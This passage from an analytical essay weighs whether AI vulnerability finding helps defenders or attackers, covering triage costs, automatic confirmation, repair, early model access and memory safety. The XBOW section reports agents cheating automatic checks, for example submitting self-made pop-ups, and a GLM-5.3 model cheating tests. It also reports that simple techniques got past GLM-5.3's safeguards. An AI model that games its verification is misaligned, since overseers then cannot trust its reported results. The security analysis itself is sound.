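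These fees leave out people's time, and a benchmark checks patches automatically, so the results can be consistent with Anthropic's statement that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws are now the bottleneck. If a maintainer's time is worth $60 an hour, ten minutes reading a patch costs $10, almost as much as the most expensive search.

The tests also leave out some of the attackers' work. In the original EVMbench results, agents exploited up to 72.2% of a selected set of flaws. Peng and colleagues then tested five agents on 22 real thefts that happened after the models' release. The agents had to prepare each attack and make a profit without hints. All 110 attempts failed, although the best agent at detection had identified 65% of the flaws. The newest of those models came out in February 2026, so later ones may do better. Still, the result shows that a stricter definition of success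 can lower attackers' scores as much as defenders'.

No comparable test measures whether operators install a fix. In the contest, the defending agent changed the running machine directly. In the other tests, the defender's work ends when a patch passes, and no operator has to find out about it, check that it is safe to install or wait for a hospital viewer's manufacturer to adopt it. If AI repaired 85% of flaws, as GPT-5.5 did under the easiest test, and half of the affected machines received each fix before an attack, a machine would on average be protected against about 43% of the flaws. Repairing every flaw would raise that to only 50%, because half of the machines would still lack each fix when attacked.

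## What would shift the balance

Like perfect repair, any proposal to help defenders achieves little if it speeds up one stage of their work and findings then pile up at the next. In the capacity model's earlier example, a 50% overlap and a 20% chance of fixing a shared flaw left 18 of the attackers' 20 exploits open. A change helps defenders if it reduces the number of exploits, raises the overlap or makes a fix more likely. Some changes also let attackers build more exploits, which can cancel the benefit.

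### Automatic confirmation

Asking a model whether its own finding is real works badly when real flaws are rare. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 talk about the security firm XBOW's AI agents, Dolan-Gavitt explains why by describing a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Testing 10,000 people would flag the one who is ill and about 100 who are healthy, so only about 1% of positive results would be correct. Letting the agents run commands did not solve the problem. One agent appeared to have read a server's password file, but a misplaced quotation mark had caused it to read its own machine's password file instead.

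XBOW responded by requiring evidence that ordinary, non-AI code can check. In one method, testers plant a long random string before the search in a place no outsider should be able to read, such as a database, another user's private profile or a file outside the folders that a web server shares. An agent that returns the string has found a way to reach it, since nobody could guess it.

Another method tests for SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on a website's database. The agent must supply two web requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and one that should make it pause for five. The checking program sends both requests itself and measures the difference in delay, because a site that is merely slow would delay both by about the same amount.

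A check can also be too strict. When an agent reports a flaw that lets outsiders read a server's files, a lenient check requires one web request that returns the server's password file, while a strict check requires a program that returns any file on the server, given its name. The strict check accepts fewer false findings, but it also rejects real flaws that expose only some files or that the agent can't turn into a general tool.

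Which check is better depends on who is using it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are real. The lenient check passes all 100 plus 45 false ones, while the strict check passes 80 real ones and nothing else. The lenient check therefore passes 65 findings that the strict one rejects, and 20 of them (31%) are real. In the earlier example, examining a finding cost $500 and missing a real flaw did $10,000 of harm on average, so a group was worth examining if more than 5% of its findings were real. A maintainer with those costs would do better with the lenient check, and an attacker who wants one good exploit would do better with the strict one.

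Agents also passed some of XBOW's checks without finding a flaw. To confirm cross-site scripting, the checking program opened a web address and watched for a pop-up on the target's site. One agent submitted an address that was itself code telling the browser to open a pop-up, so the pop-up didn't depend on a flaw in the site. In another case, the team had accidentally switched off the browser rule that stops one site from interfering with another, and the agent used this to rewrite the browser's history. A third cheat was possible because the team accepted a message in the browser's log in place of a pop-up. Dolan-Gavitt considers planted secrets fairly resistant to cheating, because an agent can't predict a random string.

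Newer models still cheat. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download cheated in tests by the firm Irregular. Anyone who relies on an automatic check therefore also has to keep looking for ways to cheat it.

An agent can retrieve a planted string without cheating and still not have found a vulnerability. Many home storage devices deliberately let users read every file on the server, so an agent that fetches the string from one of them has found a feature. Dolan-Gavitt also says that some kinds of flaw are inherently hard to check automatically, including mistakes in an application's own rules about who may do what. The curl project had similar difficulty deciding which of the bugs Anthropic reported were vulnerabilities.

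Dolan-Gavitt concluded in 2025 that models could not yet be trusted to validate their own findings, but expected that this might change, and it has since changed a good deal. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, used Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, to find 2,000 bugs in its own systems. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare's team considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers. When most findings are real, an automatic check saves little work by removing false ones, but it can still save the time people spend reproducing the real ones.

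EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that Anthropic's outside reviewers had dealt with 5,008 candidates by 26 August. By 2 November the total was 6,376, an increase of about 20 a day. At that pace, the reviewers would need more than four years to deal with the remaining 31,590.

But faster confirmation would not lead directly to more fixes, because Anthropic already had thousands of confirmed findings that it had not reported. When XBOW's agents attacked web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software, its checks also confirmed flaws faster than the company could report them. By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 flaws, and about 650 more were waiting. Dolan-Gavitt says the hardest part to automate was finding maintainers and sending them reports. One project had not replied after 90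 days.

Confirming flaws automatically makes a fix more likely only where confirmation is the slowest step. That may be true of a company with its own developers ready to make repairs, but an overloaded volunteer mostly gets a longer list of confirmed flaws.

### When attackers use the same checks

Guo and colleagues object that attackers can use defensive tools too. They use the term "equivalence classes" for cases where building a defensive ability also builds an offensive one. Their examples include automatic proofs of concept and root-cause analysis, which can help a maintainer understand a flaw or an attacker find and exploit it.

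One could reply that defenders save more because they have more findings to check. In the earlier example of 1,000 candidates, of which 100 were real, a check that took no time and removed the 900 false findings would save the maintainer 900 hours. The attacker would reach a first exploit after about 24 hours instead of 240, saving about 216 hours.

The reply is right about hours, but the attacker gains more speed. If each repair takes ten hours, the maintainer's total work, including triage, falls by 45%, from 2,000 hours to 1,100, while the attacker's work falls by 90%. A defender racing to close a particular flaw before the first exploit appears could therefore be worse off than before.

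In practice attackers probably gain less than this, because many of them already have a check like Heelan's test harness. Owners also have checks that attackers lack. For example, only the provider of a hosted service can plant a secret on its machines. For several kinds of flaw, an outsider has to rely on less certain checks, which Dolan-Gavitt expects to produce somewhat more false positives.

Attackers can plant secrets in their own copies of downloadable software, so a published checking tool gives them most of the benefit it gives a maintainer. Automatic confirmation should therefore favour defenders most for hosted services and least for popular open-source programs whose maintainers are already behind on fixes.

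A proof of concept for one flaw should be considered separately from a tool that generates proofs of concept. It benefits only the maintainer if the finder attaches it to a private report, but it mainly saves attackers work if someone publishes it before operators have the fix.

### Automatic repair

Attackers don't need to write patches, so automatic repair should favour defenders more clearly. Guo and colleagues do list patch generation among their reusable tools, because a system that can write patches can also write malware and exploits. But attackers will get better code-writing models whether or not anybody builds a repair tool.

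DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested fully automatic repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, whose final was in August 2025. Seven teams entered AI systems that had to work without human help to find and patch flaws the organisers had planted in real open-source programs. By DARPA's count, the teams together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for those. These are pooled results, so no single system did as well.

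The contest's scoring penalised inaccurate submissions, which gave teams a reason to check their work before sending it. Outside a contest, the recipient has to deal with most mistakes, as curl's maintainers did when they sorted through Anthropic's 45 reports.

Guo and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025 and could cite few real-world examples of AI repair. One was a fix from this competition for the database program SQLite. Models have since become much better at repair, but only 59% of the best agent's patches in *PatchBench* both withstood new attacking inputs and kept the program working.

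Failures of this kind reduce the benefit of faster repair. Suppose AI doubles the number of patches in the capacity model, but only 59% of them hold. The chance that a shared flaw gets a working fix then rises from 20% to about 24%, instead of the 40% it would reach if every patch held. A maintainer could have one agent attack another agent's patch, much as the 2026 tests do. A bad patch would still need more work, but the maintainer would learn this before releasing it to users.

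Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerability reports, argues in Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability Coordination at Vulnapalooza* that, for now, even when AI supplies the fix, a person has to review the tests to make sure the fix does not break the software or its connections to other programs. By 22 May 2026, maintainers had patched 97 (6%) of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported. By November the proportion was 12%, but this is only weak evidence that repair has sped up, because maintainers had also had longer to work on the early reports.

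According to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic now intends to send a patch or a temporary protection with each report where it can. But the patches in its reports to curl seldom spared the maintainers the work of developing a fix.

More repairs also mean more patches for operators to install. Anthropic says that a single release from Palo Alto Networks, a maker of security products, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Luta Security argues that telling operators to patch faster does not work when the queue is ten times as long as last year. It cites figures from Verizon, the telecoms company, showing that 31% of breaches in 2025 began with an exploited vulnerability, up from roughly 5% in 2023. In the great majority of cases, the victim had not installed an existing patch, so better automatic repair would have done little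 to help.

### Owners who search their own code

A company that scans its own code does not have to find a maintainer, write a report for strangers or agree on a disclosure date. If it scans before release, operators have no patch to install and attackers never receive the flawed version. For each flaw caught this way, the chance of a fix is effectively 100%. In the image-decoder example, a scan that found the faulty multiplication before release would have saved the hospital from waiting for its viewer's manufacturer.

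The reported results of such scans are impressive, though they count different things. The first row of this table comes from EconoTimes and the second from Anthropic's May update:

| Who made the fixes | Fixed | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 18,000 | "Security issues" in its internal systems |
| Mozilla | 271 | Vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox |
| Open-source maintainers | 629 of 5,087 reported | Vulnerabilities that Anthropic disclosed to 680 projects |

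Anthropic's fix rate can't be compared with that of open-source maintainers because nobody has said how many internal issues the company found, so the figures don't show that it fixes flaws almost 30 times as well. A "security issue" could be a careless setting or an outdated component, and one mistake repeated in many places may count many times. The open-source number also leaves out anything that maintainers found and fixed themselves.

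Mozilla's number is easier to interpret because it counts vulnerabilities in a single product. The 271 were more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla fixed them in a new version of Firefox, but some had probably been in earlier versions, in which case users were exposed until they updated.

Still, the pattern is probably real, since businesses using Anthropic's scanning tool also fixed their own code quickly. By late May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 more serious flaws reported to them, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed ones. An owner with developers on staff would not have had this queue between confirmation and repair.

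The protection a scan gives depends on which flaws attackers can still find afterwards. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and its owner scans it and fixes the 500 that turn up. If attackers search independently and just as well, they will find about half of the remaining 500, or 250. If they use the same model as the owner and it always finds the same flaws, they will find none.

Guo and colleagues suggested that randomness in AI models might lead attackers and defenders to different flaws, so that attackers would benefit even if defenders searched harder. But Anthropic later wrote, in November 2026, that it was seeing more rediscovery as models improved, and that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. It gave no rate, so the overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders find could still be far from complete.

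If a better model can find 700 of the original 1,000 flaws, including the 500 the owner has already fixed, attackers who get it first have 200 new flaws to choose from. Owners therefore have to repeat the scan with every better model, preferably before attackers get it.

### Early access for defenders

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners through Project Glasswing. It kept the model from the public because it thought nobody had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Within about six weeks, the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical.

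In the capacity model, early access lets defenders find flaws that attackers will be able to find later, which raises the overlap in advance. Meanwhile, attackers have to build exploits with weaker tools. Both benefits end when attackers get a model that is about as good.

Open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, now take only a few months to match the cyber abilities of closed models, which people can use only through their developers. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI testing institute, AISI, found that the best open-weight models in July 2026 performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI, a US government testing centre, made a similar estimate for GLM-5.2, one of the models in AISI's comparison. It judged that GLM-5.2, released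 in June, had about the same cyber ability as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. According to Luta Security, Anthropic expected models of that class to become public within six to eighteen months, but it took less than six. On 29 September, Anthropic's paper *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) announced that such models "have now arrived". GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, can build complete exploits on its own. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

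A five-month lead also gives defenders less than five months' worth of installed fixes, because installation takes time. Suppose a maintainer fixes 100 flaws a month and operators take two months to install each fix. When the lead ends, operators have installed only the fixes from the first three months, or 300 out of 500. With a four-month lead, they would have installed 200. Losing one month of the lead therefore removes a third of the installed fixes, because the installation delay stays the same.

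This makes very short leads almost useless for anyone but the fastest companies. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai gave vetted security partners two weeks with the model before releasing its weights. Anthropic's average for patching a serious bug was also two weeks, which would leave no time to install the patch.

Early access also reaches only some defenders. The 50 or so Glasswing partners build software that many others depend on, but most maintainers and operators were not included. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) describes wider access for companies' security teams in August, with mandatory human review of the results, but by then the head start was nearly over.

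Early access may matter less than these numbers imply. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) points out that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. If so, skilled attackers could too, and keeping the model private delayed them less than it otherwise would have. The end of the lead has not brought an obvious disaster either. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, saw little public evidence of serious attacks with GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release.

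That last point is weak evidence of safety. A developer can't see what people do with a model on their own machines, so an attack that used GLM-5.3 might never be traced to it. A month is also a short time for attackers to find flaws, build exploits and get caught. Defenders can use the model too, including those who never had access to Mythos.

Keeping a flaw secret also gives maintainers a head start, which is shrinking for the same reason. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 90 before disclosing a high-severity or critical flaw, and 45 days for any other. It will make exceptions for software that is hard to update, and the new limits do not apply to findings that no person has reviewed. Anthropic argues that 90 days made sense when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months, but it no longer expects that.

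Shorter deadlines help only if they lead to earlier fixes. Some maintainers have missed the old 90-day deadline for serious flaws, and Anthropic is giving them another 30 days before it publishes. The result will show whether they needed more pressure or more help.

### Removing whole classes of flaw

All these changes still leave defenders handling flaws one at a time. Anderson's shared repair, the compiler change that removes every stack overflow at once, avoids most of this work. Memory-safe languages such as Rust do something similar for new code by preventing a program from reading or writing outside its own memory. They usually do this by rejecting the code before it runs or by stopping the program when it attempts such an access.

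If the image decoder were written in Rust, it could still contain the same careless multiplication and reserve the same 65,536 bytes, but the program would stop at the second row of pixels instead of overwriting other memory. An attacker could still crash it with the fuzzer's file, which might be a nuisance for a web shop, but could not use the overflow to run code. The maintainer could fix it as an ordinary bug, without having to work out what an expert could do with it.

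In the capacity model, this makes many of the attackers' exploits useless at once, including exploits for flaws that no defender has found. Its benefit therefore does not depend on overlap or on choosing the right flaws to fix. Attackers gain nothing by adopting the same languages, so the equivalence-class objection does not apply.

Google has the best-known evidence that this works in a large product. In November 2025 it reported that memory-safety errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20%, mainly because developers wrote new code in memory-safe languages, without rewriting most of the old code. Google's explanation is that new code contains most of the flaws, because people gradually find and fix the ones in older code. But AI models are now finding flaws in programs that people have reviewed for decades, so old code may contain more than the earlier record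 suggested.

Memory safety also does nothing about many other kinds of flaw. Cohttp is written in OCaml, which is a memory-safe language, and outsiders could still request files that they were not supposed to see. Nearly half of the flaws that Dolan-Gavitt's team reported were one form of cross-site scripting, which has nothing to do with memory. (The team was searching web applications, so its results say little about how common such flaws are elsewhere.)

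Guo and colleagues describe a more ambitious approach, formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that a program has certain properties. It can rule out more than memory errors, but it covers only the properties that somebody has stated precisely. It has also taken a lot of work. The proofs for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took tens of person-years, and changing verified software means redoing parts of the proof. AI can now write some of these proofs, which should make formal verification practical for more programs. The method is most useful where a small piece of code protects everything else, such as the boundary of a sandbox.

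Removing unneeded code takes much less work. If the web shop never uses one of the decoder's old image formats, it can switch that format off, and attackers can no longer reach any flaw in that format's code through the shop. Security people call this reducing the attack surface. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* that Anthropic used its model for this task in 25 open-source projects. Ticong (2026) adds in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* that the issues included protections that had been silently disabled, and that some led to fixes in OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to remote machines.

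Constantin quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake as saying that attack surface reduction is "the one thing that reliably works." Luta Security also recommends it, because its benefits don't depend on how fast anybody can install patches. The number 493 is not evidence that it works, since it counts problems found, not attacks prevented. But the reasoning is sound, because an operator who turns off an unused feature doesn't have to know which of its flaws are real. Somebody may turn out to need the feature, so a person should check each removal.

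None of these changes would help software that nobody can patch. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier predicts that AI will favour defenders in new software, because developers will find and fix flaws as they write it. He is less confident about old software, much of which runs in cheap connected devices and industrial equipment, often without a security team and sometimes without any way to install a patch. He expects attackers to concentrate on old software if defenders can find its flaws but can't reliably fix them.

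New software does not replace these systems quickly. A criminal who will accept any victim can keep attacking the owners of old equipment, who become relatively more attractive targets as everyone else gets safer. A state agency with one target benefits only if that target still uses old equipment, though a large hospital or power company almost certainly does.

Schneier suggests protecting such systems with a form of virtual patching, in which AI inspects incoming data and blocks attacks. He considers this less powerful than repairing the software, but still valuable. For the hospital in the example, a simple filter that refuses images with impossible dimensions would stop this attack, because the old viewer would never open the file.
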